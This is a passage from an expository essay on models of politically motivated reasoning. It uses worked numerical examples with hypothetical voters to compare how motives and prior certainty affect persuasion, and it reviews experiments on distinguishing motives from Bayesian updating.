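This is an average of M and a, with more weight on a when the motive is stronger or the voter is less certain. Priya concludes 1.23 and Owen 0. Priya ends up below M because she wanted to rate the politician one point above average and the evidence was better than that. Little and colleagues point out that a neutral voter, with a = 0, also departs from the evidence and concludes 0.62, because in this model someone with no feelings about the politician wants to find him average.

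### Divergence and desensitisation

These motives can lead voters with different preferences to different conclusions from the same evidence, which Little and colleagues call divergence. They can also make conclusions change less than they should when the evidence changes, which they call desensitisation.

Wanting a large partisan conclusion produces only divergence. Priya and Owen end up 1.6 points apart, but a report one point better would have raised both their conclusions by 0.8, the same as Una's. Wanting to stay near the prior produces only desensitisation. Priya and Owen agree, but the extra point would have raised their conclusions by only 0.31. Wanting to match one's affinity produces both effects. Their conclusions are 1.23 points apart, and the extra point would again have raised them by only 0.31.

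The shape of v explains the difference. Desensitisation occurs when v curves downwards, so that each further rise in the conclusion adds less appeal. Good news then raises the estimate but also weakens the wish to go higher, which cancels part of the news's effect. This does not happen when v is a straight line. Divergence occurs when voters with a greater affinity gain more from a higher conclusion.

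In the two desensitised cases, the weight on the report is K/(1 + 2δV), where K is the Bayesian weight from the normal model. The general formula in Little and colleagues' appendix mistakenly has the noise variance σ² in the numerator of K instead of the prior variance τ². This error would change K from 0.8 to 0.2 for Priya and Owen, and would imply that voters respond more to less reliable reports. It does not affect the paper's results about motives, which depend only on the weight being positive and on how it changes with δ.

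Little and colleagues use the distinction to ask whether motivated voters hold politicians less accountable. In their model, an incumbent chooses how much effort to make, and effort improves the results voters see. Desensitisation always reduces effort, because improving results then gains the incumbent fewer votes. Divergence has no effect if the median voter is neutral. Otherwise it can increase or reduce effort, depending on whether it makes the race closer. For example, if an incumbent is behind and the median voter likes him, stronger partisanship brings him nearer to winning and gives him more reason to work. Disagreement between the parties is therefore a poor measure of how much motivated reasoning harms accountability.

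Desensitisation can also differ between good and bad news. Little considers a supporter who always prefers a higher conclusion but gains less from each further step, as with v(x) = −e^(−x). If V = 0.8 and δ = 1, a Bayesian mean of 1.6 leads this supporter to conclude 1.74, which is only 0.14 too high. A Bayesian mean of −1.6 leads to a conclusion of −0.40, which is 1.2 too high. The distortion grows as the news gets worse, though worse news still lowers the conclusion.

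### Distorting a belief one does not care about

The formula can also explain why people adopt beliefs they have no particular wish to hold. In Little's example, a reader who likes a politician sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. The reader doesn't care about the newspaper, but the less biased it is, the harder it is to think well of the politician. A reader who wants a coherent view may therefore decide that the newspaper is biased.

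If the message equals the politician's quality, minus the newspaper's bias against her, plus random error, the reader's beliefs about quality and bias become positively correlated once the reader has seen the message. The distortion of the belief about bias is then δv′(x) multiplied by the covariance between the two beliefs. If the prior variance is 4 for quality and 1 for bias, and the error variance is 1, then after the message the variance for quality is 1.33 and the covariance is 0.67. With δv′(x) = 1, the reader's wish raises the estimate of the politician's quality by 1.33 points and the estimate of the newspaper's bias by 0.67. If the two beliefs were independent, the estimate of bias would stay at its Bayesian value, because the logarithm in the formula splits independent beliefs into separate terms.

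In the previous section, Nadia also lost trust in a commentator who contradicted her, although she had no preference for either answer. Distrust of an unwelcome source therefore does not by itself show that a reader is motivated. Little makes a similar point about starting beliefs. If a wish shaped the conclusion that someone drew last year, a researcher who measures that conclusion today will record it as a prior, and may attribute the person's next reaction to that prior alone.

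### What more evidence does

V multiplies the motive in all three cases, so more evidence weakens the motive's effect by lowering V. The table shows the results of adding further independent reports with σ² = 1 and an average of 2. Where Priya's and Owen's conclusions differ, it lists Priya's first.

| Reports | No motive (M) | Large partisan conclusion | Stay near zero | Match affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
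| 1 | 1.60 | 2.40 and 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.23 and 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.12 and 1.65 | 1.28 | 1.60 and 0.96 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 2.03 and 1.91 | 1.75 | 1.86 and 1.64 |

With unlimited independent evidence, V falls to zero and every column reaches 2, so in this model such evidence eventually overcomes any motive of fixed strength. But if all the reports shared an error with variance 0.5 because they drew on the same official figures, V could never fall below 0.44. Priya and Owen would then stay 0.89 points apart for ever if each wanted a large partisan conclusion.

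### The wish as extra evidence

Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In his model, a person's log odds between two events are the log odds that their information justifies, plus δ times the difference between what they would gain from each. A wish therefore acts like one extra message. If that message has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises a belief that should be 50 per cent to 75 per cent, but raises one that should be 1 per cent only to about 3 per cent. Because the wish adds a fixed amount to the log odds, enough evidence can overcome it.

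When the belief is normal and the gain is proportional to a politician's competence, the curve shifts by δVa and keeps its width. The new mean equals the conclusion Priya and Owen reach when they want a large partisan one. Mayraz also allows a negative δ, which describes a pessimist who finds the worse outcome more likely because it is worse.

Mayraz's model also predicts that beliefs change when the stakes change. An optimist planning a picnic should think sunshine more likely than if she were staying at home. If the picnic depends on a sick friend's recovery, news that the friend has recovered should make her more confident of sunshine, although the friend's health has no bearing on the weather. Mayraz cites an experiment by Klein and Kunda as support. Participants rated a player in a history quiz as considerably more able when they expected the player to be their teammate rather than their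 opponent. The experimenters had assigned the teams, so the participants' earlier beliefs do not easily explain the difference.

The effect of a wish to believe something depends heavily on whether it counts once or with every new message. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes motivated reasoning as a distortion in how people process information, so it could act on each message. If every message favours an unwelcome truth by 1.5 to 1 and the wish favours the pleasant answer by 2 to 1, two messages outweigh a wish that counts once. But if the wish acts on each message, every message moves the odds by 4 to 3 towards the pleasant answer, and more evidence makes the person more wrong. Unlimited evidence then leads to the truth only if messages are, on average, stronger than the wish.

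### Pleasant beliefs and selective memory

Some economists suppose that people choose their beliefs for the pleasure of holding them. In a model by Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), as Mayraz describes it, a person weighs this pleasure against the poor decisions that a false belief would cause. Mayraz gives the example of someone deciding whether to hire a tent for a wedding reception. If she forms her belief about the weather before deciding, optimism could leave the guests in the rain, so she allows herself little or none. If she forms it after hiring the tent, optimism can no longer affect her decision, so she can be certain of sunshine.

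Here the harm from acting on a wrong belief limits the distortion, and the amount of evidence matters only through its effect on that harm. Once the person has hired the tent and has no decision left to make, the belief can stay wrong whatever the forecast, short of outright proof. A voter's beliefs about a politician may be closer to this case, because a single vote almost never decides an election. In Little's model, by contrast, the voter's belief becomes less plausible whenever it departs from the evidence, even if nothing depends on it.

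Bénabou and Tirole (2002) proposed that people protect their self-confidence by forgetting bad news, because confidence can help them persist with work they would otherwise abandon. Whether unlimited evidence overcomes this selective memory depends on whether people allow for their own forgetting.

For example, favourable reports might make up 70 per cent of the news about a competent politician and 30 per cent of the news about an incompetent one. A supporter hears 100 reports about an incompetent politician, 30 of them favourable, and forgets 60 per cent of the unfavourable ones. She remembers 30 favourable reports and 28 unfavourable ones. If she does not allow for what she has forgotten, she will think the politician is probably competent, and further reports will make her more confident. If she knows how much bad news she forgets, she will realise that a competent politician would have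 left her with about 70 favourable memories and 12 unfavourable ones, and she will correctly conclude that this one is incompetent.

### Misreading contrary evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe a person who misreads evidence without knowing it. The person starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of messages, each of which supports the true one with probability, say, 0.7. Once they lean towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary message as a supporting one with probability q. They then apply Bayes' rule to what they think they saw.

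Suppose somebody's first few messages happened to favour the false hypothesis. Of the next 100 messages, about 30 will support it and 70 will contradict it. If q is 0.2, they misread 14 of the 70 as support, so they count 44 messages for the false hypothesis and 56 against, and gradually correct themselves. If q is 0.4, they misread 28 and count 58 for and 42 against, so they grow more confident in the false hypothesis and can end up practically certain of it. Unlimited evidence corrects the error if q is below 1 − 1/(2 × 0.7), or about 0.29, but may make it permanent if q is higher. Even with a higher q, a person whose first messages happened to be right will become certain of the truth.

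Nobody in this model prefers either hypothesis. People defend whatever they already believe, even if they would rather it were false. In Little and colleagues' model, by contrast, people want to stay near zero, but a reluctant voter still reads every report correctly and always reaches the truth eventually. Little cites one study that separates what people expect from what they want. In it, people changed their beliefs a good deal after seeing presidential polls that contradicted their expectations but pleased them, which suggests that preferences mattered, not just prior beliefs.

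### Accepting a belief as a decision

In the models of the psychologist Francesco Rigoli, people unconsciously calculate a Bayesian posterior and then decide which hypothesis to accept, according to what they expect to gain or lose by accepting it. They experience the chosen hypothesis as true. Rigoli (2021), in *Masters of suspicion*, applies this to politics and argues that people accept the hypothesis they would lose more by wrongly rejecting, which may not be the one they wish were true. A conservative who values tradition would prefer that immigration not harm it. But wrongly denying such harm would mean failing to defend tradition, so he tends to accept that the harm is real. In Little and colleagues' model, a voter who disliked that conclusion would lean away from it.

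*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the general version of this trade-off, which resembles Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because of what there is to gain. In one of its simulations, accepting a hypothesis is worth 5 if it is true and 2 if it is false. A person who has already said that climate change is a hoax also gets a bonus, R, for continuing to say so, whether or not it is true. If p is the Bayesian probability of a hoax, keeping this belief is worth 2 + 3p + R and giving it up is worth 5 − 3p, so the person keeps it when p is above (3 − R)/6. This threshold is 50 per cent without a bonus, 33 per cent with a bonus of 1, and 17 per cent with a bonus of 2.

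With a bonus above 3, the person will keep the belief even if the evidence rules it out. Unlimited evidence therefore overcomes the motive only if the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between being right and being wrong. Rigoli considers offering a person a billion dollars to believe that Putin is president of the United States. He argues that such offers will rarely work, because the value people attach to a payoff levels off as the payoff grows. But the offer will fail only if that value levels off below what the person would lose by being wrong.

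Rigoli's evidence for this theory includes an experiment by Harris and colleagues about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some of the apples are poisonous. Participants rated the danger as more probable when the child's father could respond to their estimate by building a fence than when he could do nothing. This fits the idea that people lean towards a belief when wrongly rejecting it would do more harm. But participants who wanted the fence may have deliberately given a higher probability than they believed.

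The theory also allows backfire. In another simulation, a person who is undecided about climate change sees evidence that raises its probability to 70 per cent. Accepting climate change would then be worth 4.1, and accepting that it is a hoax 2.9. But if the message came from somebody the person dislikes, agreeing may be less appealing. If that lowers the value of accepting climate change by 2, to 2.1, the person decides that it is a hoax. Rigoli argues that accounts without motives cannot explain backfire, but participants in the Stick Contest also moved against weak evidence, and they had no reason to prefer either answer. Backfire cannot happen in Little and colleagues' three cases, because the new conclusion always lies between the old one and the latest message.

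## Who is easier to move when uncertainty and motives combine

An uncertain person responds more to a message, because the Bayesian weight K is larger when the prior is vague. A motive also shifts an uncertain person's conclusion further from the Bayesian mean, because the shift grows with the posterior variance V. So it is not obvious whether an open-minded partisan or a dogmatic person with no stake in the answer is easier to persuade. Little and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the results below follow from their formula by algebra.

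### A wish to match one's liking

A voter who wants their view of a politician's competence to match their affinity a concludes (M + 2δVa)/(1 + 2δV). Dividing the top and bottom by V, and replacing M/V with m/τ² + s/σ², gives

x = (m/τ² + s/σ² + 2δa)/(1/τ² + 1/σ² + 2δ).

The conclusion is an average of the prior mean, the message and the affinity a, each weighted by its precision. The affinity has precision 2δ, so if δ = 1 and reports have variance σ² = 1, it counts as much as two earlier reports that both put the politician's competence at a.

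*(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (Bronnikov, 2025) reaches the same result with whole distributions instead of single best guesses. Its decision-maker wants a belief that stays close to the Bayesian one but puts weight on pleasant possibilities. The best compromise is the Bayesian curve multiplied by e^v(x) and rescaled. When v(x) = −δ(a − x)², the multiplier is a normal curve centred on a with precision 2δ, so the motive both shifts and narrows the belief, as real evidence would.

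To find how far a message moves somebody, let P = 1/τ² + 2δ be the combined precision of the prior and the wish. Before the message, the person concludes x₀ = (m/τ² + 2δa)/P. Afterwards the top of the formula is Px₀ + s/σ² and the bottom is P + 1/σ², so the person moves by

x − x₀ = (s − x₀)/(1 + σ²P) = (s − x₀)/(1 + σ²/τ² + 2δσ²).

This rule is the same as the normal model's, except that the precision is larger and the distance is measured from the current conclusion instead of the prior mean. The table shows what fraction of that distance people with Una's and Carl's priors cover when σ² = 1.

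| Strength of motive δ | Open-minded (τ² = 4) | Dogmatic (τ² = 0.25) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.3 |

The open-minded person still covers more of the distance in every row, but the gap narrows quickly. The motive adds the same precision to both people, which affects the open-minded person more because they started with less. Equal motives can nearly close the gap but can't reverse it.

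Unequal motives can make a dogmatic person easier to move than an open-minded one. Carl, who is dogmatic, has P = 4 because he has no motive (δ = 0), which requires more than being neutral (a = 0). An open-minded partisan has P = 0.25 + 2δ, which exceeds 4 when δ is above 1.875. At δ = 2.5, she moves 16 per cent of the way to a message and Carl moves 20 per cent. If the dogmatic person also has a motive, he is still easier to move when the open-minded person's δ exceeds his by more than 1.875.

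How far someone moves depends on both her starting distance from the report and the fraction of that distance she covers. Priya, the open-minded supporter with δ = 1 and a = 1, starts at 0.89. Rosa supports the politician just as strongly but has Carl's prior, so she starts at 0.33. A report of s = 2 moves Priya by 0.34 and Rosa by 0.24. These movements differ much less than their fractions do, because Rosa started further from the report. A report of s = 1 moves Priya by 0.03 and Rosa by 0.10. Rosa moves further than Priya for any report between about 0.71 and 1.37.

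A person can also change their mind when a neutral observer would not. Little uses this to explain impostor syndrome, in which successful people fear that others will find them out. In his example, somebody with an ability of 2 scores 2 on an accurate test but concludes that their ability is 1, to avoid seeming conceited. They therefore expect to score about 1 next time. When they score 2 again, the observer is not surprised, but the person has done a point better than they expected.

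### A wish for the highest conclusion

Some partisans may want to think as well of their politician as they plausibly can. Their conclusion is M + δVa, and the wish does not reduce their responsiveness. Before the message, V is τ², so their conclusion is x₀ = m + δaτ². The message adds K(s − m) to the mean and lowers the variance by Kτ², which reduces the wish's contribution by δaKτ². The conclusion therefore moves by K(s − x₀). The open-minded partisan covers 0.8 of the distance from x₀ to s and the dogmatic one 0.2, whatever the strength of the motive.

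With m = 0, δ = 1 and a = 1, Priya now concludes 4 before any message and Rosa concludes 0.25. The shift is δVa, as in Mayraz's model. Bronnikov's corollary for this case mistakenly gives half of that.

| | Before any message | After s = 2 | After s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (open-minded) | 4.00 | 2.40 | −0.80 |
| Rosa (dogmatic) | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The same favourable report lowers Priya's estimate by 1.6 and raises Rosa's by 0.35. The report is more favourable than the earlier evidence justified, so Priya's Bayesian mean rises from 0 to 1.6. But the report is well below the 4 she had let herself believe, so her estimate falls. A pollster who knew only that a supporter had heard praise for her candidate and then thought less of him might record a backfire, although Priya moved towards the report.

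A hostile report moves Priya by 4.8 and Rosa by 0.45. Judged by movement alone, Priya, the open-minded partisan, is the easiest person in the example to persuade, and a stronger wish makes her seem easier still. With δ = 2, she starts at 8 and falls by 8, to 0. She moves further than she did with the weaker wish, but ends up with a higher opinion of the politician. An opponent's campaign that measured only movement would therefore misjudge which voters it had won over.

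All this assumes that Priya had settled on an estimate before the report arrived. A conclusion of 4 is two standard deviations above her prior mean, where her prior density is 14 per cent of its peak, so it is a stretch but not absurd. A voter who had never thought about the politician might form her first conclusion only on hearing the report. She would start at 2.4, so nobody would see her estimate fall.

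### Stirring up the wish

A persuader can try to strengthen a wish instead of supplying evidence, for example by reminding supporters whose side they are on. If supporters want the highest conclusion, raising δ by one moves their conclusion by V, their variance. Before any report, this moves Priya from 4 to 8 and Rosa from 0.25 to 0.5, so Priya moves sixteen times as far. After one report of s = 2, it moves Priya from 2.4 to 3.2 and Rosa from 0.6 to 0.8, so Priya moves only four times as far. After sixteen reports, their variances are 0.06 and 0.05, and the reminder has about the same small effect on both. A campaign that relies on loyalty would therefore work best early, among people who know least.

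Reminders have less predictable effects on voters who want their opinion of a politician to match their affinity, a, because strengthening that wish moves their opinion towards a, which can mean raising or lowering it. After the same report, raising δ, the strength of the wish, from 1 to 2 lifts Rosa's opinion from 0.57 to 0.67 but lowers Priya's from 1.23 to 1.14, because Priya already thought better of the politician than she liked him.

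*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on whether such a wish can be prompted. In its first experiment, people considered real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both American parties. Some learned which party's politicians backed a proposition before reading reasons for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. If an endorsement prompted a partisan wish, it should have affected how people judged the reasons that followed, and so had more effect when it came first. Little and Nunnari found no sign of this. Endorsements moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did, but a person who trusts their own party's judgement would respond that way without any such wish.

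The second experiment left out political parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading four pieces of information, those who argued for the proposition ended up 7.1 percentage points more likely to support it than those who argued against it. Learning their side before reading widened the gap by another 4.7 points. About half of that increase appeared during the reading, before anyone had written an argument.

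The results of this experiment look more like a wish for a high conclusion than the affinity case, in which arguing makes people less responsive to evidence. The wish clearly shifted people's conclusions, but it is less clear that it dulled their response to evidence. If it had, the balance of the information should have mattered less to those who knew their side. The estimates lean in that direction but are not statistically significant. Few people would have felt strongly about the propositions, which were on subjects such as whether a Texas county should keep its elected treasurer, so the pattern could be different for abortion or immigration.

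### When the dogmatic person is the easier target

The formulas usually support the standard advice to focus on undecided people, but in several cases a persuader would do better with someone who is sure.

The simplest case is when the message matches what the open-minded person already concludes. With the wish for a high conclusion, a glowing report of s = 4 leaves Priya where she was and raises Rosa from 0.25 to 1. Rosa moves further than Priya for any report between 3.25 and 5.25. Praise of their own side does little to move wishful people who know little, because they already think highly of it.

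The dogmatic person can also be easier to persuade when the open-minded person has a much stronger motive. This reversal requires a motive that resists change, such as wanting to match an affinity or stay near the prior. If people only want the highest conclusion, the fractions stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however strong the motive is.

A persuader may also need people to make a decision, not just shift their views. Suppose people vote for the politician once their conclusion reaches 1, and they want their conclusion to match their affinity, with δ = 1. Owen is the open-minded opponent, with a = −1, and Hugh is an opponent who shares Carl's prior. If independent reports average 2, with σ² = 1, the voters need the following numbers of reports.

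| Voter | Conclusion before any report | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, open-minded supporter | 0.89 | 1 |
| Rosa, dogmatic supporter | 0.33 | 4 |
| Owen, open-minded opponent | −0.89 | 5 |
| Hugh, dogmatic opponent | −0.33 | 8 |

It takes less evidence to win Rosa's vote than Owen's, even though his view shifts more than hers after each of the first four reports. If her prior mean had been 0.9 instead of 0, one report would have been enough. For a single report to be enough, it must reach at least c + σ²P(c − x₀), where c is the conclusion at which the person acts. Confidence (P) is multiplied by distance (c − x₀), so a very confident person who is already close to c can need less evidence than an uncertain person who is far from it.

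Affinity can also affect the vote directly. In the election model in Little and colleagues' appendix, a voter adds their affinity for the incumbent to their conclusion about the incumbent's competence before comparing the candidates, so an opponent demands more competence than a supporter does. If Owen must rate the politician's competence at 2 or higher to vote for them, reports averaging 2 would never persuade him, however many he saw, because his wish always keeps his conclusion slightly below their average.

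Finally, the open-minded partisan may refuse to listen. If someone who wants to reach a high conclusion knows how her own wishes work, she knows that information will leave her less room to believe what she likes, and that a more precise message will leave even less. In Bronnikov's model, she chooses to see a message only if it offers some other benefit of at least half of δ² times the expected fall in variance. With δ = 1, that is 1.6 for Priya and 0.025 for Rosa, so Priya, who would move more if she read the report, needs a benefit 64 times as large to read it.

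Bronnikov's result is different for people who are unaware of their own motives. They see no harm in listening, so they will read anything that isn't a nuisance for some other reason. Kunda's student, who felt objective while building a one-sided case for her own success, seems closer to this type. If most people are like her, this deliberate kind of avoidance should be uncommon, though people could still avoid unpleasant news for simpler reasons.

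### Beliefs that are not normal

The normal curve gives smooth answers because plausibility falls faster and faster with distance from the mean. Some beliefs have a different shape. A supporter might think that a politician is equally likely to be a fraud or a rare talent, and unlikely to be anything in between. Suppose her belief is an equal mix of two narrow normal curves centred on −2 and 2, each with a variance of 0.25. Her overall variance is 4.25, so by that measure she is about as open-minded as Priya.

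If she wants to match an affinity of 1, with δ = 1, she starts out on the favourable curve and concludes 1.67. A hostile report of −1.9 lowers her conclusion only to 1.16, but a report of −2.1 lowers it to −1.16, because the other curve is now the better compromise. Priya would conclude 0.03 and −0.03 after the same two reports. The supporter with two theories appears dogmatic until the report reaches −2, and then appears to change sides. An experimenter could therefore judge her hard to persuade after a weak message and easy to persuade after a strong one.

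In Rigoli's account, people accept whichever hypothesis has the higher expected value, so acceptance is always all-or-nothing. How easily someone can be persuaded then depends more on how close they are to switching than on how uncertain they are.

The shape of the curve matters in another way for people who want the highest conclusion. If the belief has heavy tails, so that extreme values remain fairly plausible, each step up can increase appeal by more than it reduces plausibility. The formula then has no maximum, and the person's estimate rises without limit. Priya's starting point of 4 is finite only because the normal curve has thin tails.

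### Motives that go with confidence

The comparisons with equal motives assume that the strength of people's motives, δ, is unrelated to how certain they are. If more certain people also have stronger motives, the usual gap between open-minded and dogmatic people widens. With δ = 2 for the dogmatic person and δ = 0 for the open-minded one, they move 0.11 and 0.8 of the distance to a message, a ratio of about seven to one. If people with vague priors have the stronger motives, the gap narrows and may reverse. Evidence on how motives and certainty are related is thin. Little and Nunnari found little difference in motivated processing by strength of party attachment or by prior belief about the proposition, and tentatively concluded that the situation matters more than the person. But they did not measure how certain people's priors were, so their results do not show how δ is related to the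 prior variance, τ².

If the situation does matter more, a person's δ varies with it. Una could move 0.8 of the way to a report when she reads it at home and 0.31 of the way when she has to defend a position on it that evening.

Confidence is also hard to measure separately from a wish. In Bronnikov's version of the affinity case, before any message arrives, Priya's wish has already narrowed the variance of her belief from 4 to 0.44. If asked, she would honestly say she is fairly sure. A researcher who treated that answer as her prior would correctly predict that she moves 0.31 of the way to the next report, but would attribute this to knowledge she doesn't have.

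Rigoli's model combines uncertainty and motives differently. He defines a person's confidence in a belief as the difference between its expected value and that of the next best option. Suppose, as before, that accepting a hypothesis is worth 5 if it is true and 2 if it is false. Someone who thinks there is a five in six chance that climate change is a hoax, and gets no bonus for accepting that belief, has a confidence of 2. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent but gets a bonus of 2 for accepting it has the same confidence. Asking them how certain they are could not reveal that the first person is relying on evidence and the second on the bonus.

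### Disagreement about the source

Every comparison so far has given both people the same σ². If they trust a source differently, the open-minded person can be harder to move, and a motive makes this much more likely. Dan, who had no motive, moved as little as Carl only because he thought the source was sixteen times as noisy as Carl did. If both listeners want to match their affinity and δ = 1, the open-minded one moves as little as the other when he thinks the source is only 2.7 times as noisy. The motive has already removed most of the extra distance the open-minded person would move, so an ordinary difference in trust can remove the rest.

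People's motives may also affect which sources they trust. Little considers a reader who does not know whether a news source is accurate and reaches a joint conclusion about the politician and the source. An unreliable source leaves V larger, which gives the reader more room to believe what she likes. Suppose Priya wants to rate the politician as highly as possible, with δ = 1, and thinks an outlet is equally likely to be accurate, with σ² = 1, or poor, with σ² = 16. After a hostile report of −2, Una, who has no preferred conclusion, would judge the outlet accurate. Priya judges it poor and falls from 4 only to 2.8, instead of the −0.8 she would reach if she judged it accurate. After a favourable report of 2, she judges the same outlet accurate.

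The effect is larger in stronger partisans. With δ = 2, Priya would dismiss even the favourable report, because deciding that the outlet is poor lets her believe something better than it reported. This is Little's explanation for why the strongest partisans may distrust neutral news in general. A persuader therefore cannot treat a message's reliability as fixed, since an uncertain partisan is both motivated and able to judge it less reliable.

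Very clear evidence leaves less room for this. If everyone agrees that σ² = 0.1 and the wish to match affinity has strength 1, the open-minded person covers 0.82 of the distance and the dogmatic one 0.63. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied such a case in Partygate, the scandal over gatherings in the British government while Covid-19 restrictions were in force. A video came out unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey, and even the governing party's own supporters lowered their ratings of the government's performance. Onishi argues that partisans engage in less motivated reasoning when there is clear evidence of severe misconduct and no doubt about who is responsible. That fits a small σ², but a grave scandal also puts s further from what supporters believed, and the formula predicts a larger fall for that reason alone.

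## Telling a motive from a firm prior

Priya wanted her opinion of the politician to match her liking for him, which made her look like someone who knew more about him than she did. More generally, a wish and earlier evidence can have exactly the same effect on all of a person's later beliefs. When that happens, no record of the person's reactions can show which of the two is responsible.

Suppose a pollster asks Lena and Omar how likely it is that crime fell under their mayor. Lena supports the mayor. The evidence she has read justifies even odds, but she wants the claim to be true, and this shifts her belief as much as a message favouring the claim by 3 to 1 would. Omar doesn't care either way, but he once read a sound report that favoured the claim by 3 to 1. Both put the probability that crime fell at 75 per cent. They then read an audit whose findings are nine times as probable if crime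 did not fall as if it did.

Lena's odds = 1 (evidence) × 3 (wish) × 1/9 (audit) = 1/3

Omar's odds = 3 (evidence) × 1/9 (audit) = 1/3

Both now put the probability at 25 per cent. They would also have agreed after a weaker audit or ten more audits, because Omar's old report multiplies the odds by the same factor as the other person's wish. Only somebody who knew everything the two had read could tell which of them was influenced by a wish.

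Little proved the general result in a paper circulated as *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, and returns to the problem in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). In his model, as in Bronnikov's, a motivated person multiplies the Bayesian probability of each possibility by e^v and rescales the results. Bayes' rule also multiplies and rescales, so the factor e^v can go into the prior instead. Every motivated person has what Little calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no motive and a different prior who holds identical beliefs after any signal. This remains true when people have several linked beliefs and when they learn over time. The formula for a motivated voter's conclusion likewise gives the peak of the equivalent person's posterior.

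Researchers therefore learn nothing about motives by comparing how Democrats and Republicans, or believers and doubters, respond to the same news. Showing that a Bayesian could have reacted as partisans did also does not prove that the partisans lacked a motive. Little and colleagues make a related point about their model of elections, in which motivated voters correspond to fully Bayesian voters with different preferences or information.

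### Why comparing partisans is not enough

Druckman and McGrath similarly warn that an unchanged belief does not reveal a motive, because a person who wants to be accurate may distrust the source. In the notation of the normal model, Little reproduces the effect of a motive by changing m and τ², and Druckman and McGrath do so by changing σ².

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe an experiment by Dan Kahan that shows why a motive is hard to tell from a firm prior. American partisans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of how readily people think analytically, and were told that it measured open-mindedness. Some then read that people who believe in climate change score higher on it, and others read that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case and people on the right in the second, and the most reflective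 partisans disagreed most. Partisans may have been defending their own side, but their prior beliefs could also explain the ratings. Someone who is sure that the evidence for climate change is strong will also expect open-minded people to accept it. If told that believers do badly on a test of open-mindedness, this person has good reason to doubt the test, even without a motive to defend their side.

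*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), by the same three researchers, generalises the criticism. Assigning people a flattering or unflattering version of some information also changes other things that affect their reasoning, above all how well the information fits their existing beliefs. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* relays the critics' point that partisans may dismiss a counterargument because they find it untrustworthy or irrelevant to their values, so dismissal alone cannot establish a motive.

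Researchers can try to separate a motive from a firm prior by measuring people's prior beliefs and holding them constant. *Reasoning about climate change* cites work in which this step removed the correlation between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias, because more reflective people gave their prior beliefs more weight when they evaluated new information. The paper concludes that an effect of political identity is not positive evidence of a political motive if it disappears when researchers control for priors. That seems right, but the disappearance doesn't rule out a motive either. Lena's prior of 75 per cent already reflects her wish, so holding it constant removes the influence of the wish along with that of the evidence.

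### What the equivalence leaves open

Little's result concerns a wish of fixed strength that acts once on the whole belief. An experimenter can get around it by varying the wish while keeping the information the same. If the wish is assigned at random, the two groups will have started with similar information, so any gap between their beliefs must come from the wish. Klein and Kunda came close to this with quiz players, who rated a stranger as more able when they expected to be on the same team. Party loyalty is much harder to assign at random, and Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet manipulated partisan motives cleanly.

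Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried to weaken people's motive to resist a fact. One group of survey respondents read a fact that bore on a political value judgement and then gave their actual view. Another group read the same fact as a hypothetical and said what their view would be if it were true. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical, because it commits them to nothing, and respondents did change their views less when the fact was presented as real, particularly when it was unfavourable to them. The weakness is that a hypothetical asks people to take the fact for granted, while a real claim leaves them free to doubt it. A Bayesian who only partly trusted the researchers would also change their views less when the fact was presented as real, though it is harder to see why this would apply mainly to unfavourable facts.

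A wish that affects how someone reads each new message differs from a firm prior. Suppose Lena starts at even odds, each audit favours the unwelcome answer by 3 to 1, and her wish shifts the odds back by 2 to 1 every time. Her odds on the welcome answer are 2/3 after one audit and 4/9 after two. A Bayesian who starts at odds of 2 and gives each audit its full weight also reaches 2/3 after the first audit, but falls to 2/9 after the second, so no single prior reproduces Lena's path. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) presents a model of this kind, in which preferences distort the perceived information structure and so change the posterior.

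Yet a Bayesian without Lena's motive could respond just as she does, if he thought that each audit favoured the unwelcome answer by only 1.5 to 1. To tell a motive from a low opinion of the auditors, a researcher needs to know how informative each person thinks the audits are.

### Signals of known accuracy

Hill dealt with this by telling people how accurate the signals they received were. In September 2015 he recruited 990 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant judged two political statements and one about their own score on a reasoning quiz. One of the political statements, which was true, was that median household income, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than 4 per cent between 2009 and 2012, under President Obama. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true, then gave a new probability after each of four signals from a computer.

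Hill's participants knew that each signal was right three times out of four, so every signal had a likelihood ratio of 3. To give them a reason to be honest, Hill asked for the probability p at which they would be indifferent between being paid if the statement was true and being paid with probability p. Naming anything but their real belief lowered their chance of being paid.

On the income statement, the average belief rose from 57.8 to 73.5 per cent. A Bayesian who started at 57.8 and received three true signals and one false one would have reached 92.5. Democrats rose from 49.9 to 70.4 and Republicans from 63.0 to 73.8, so the gap between the parties shrank from 13 points to about 3. Members of both parties moved towards the truth on every political statement.

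On average, people updated by 73 per cent of the Bayesian amount, so a signal multiplied their odds by about 2.2 instead of 3. Signals that agreed with a person's first answer moved them by 106 per cent of the Bayesian amount, which is statistically indistinguishable from perfect updating, while signals that disagreed moved them by only 59 per cent. Even so, the contrary signals moved people in the right direction. Somebody who started out wrong could expect three contrary signals for each supporting one, which was enough to change their mind.

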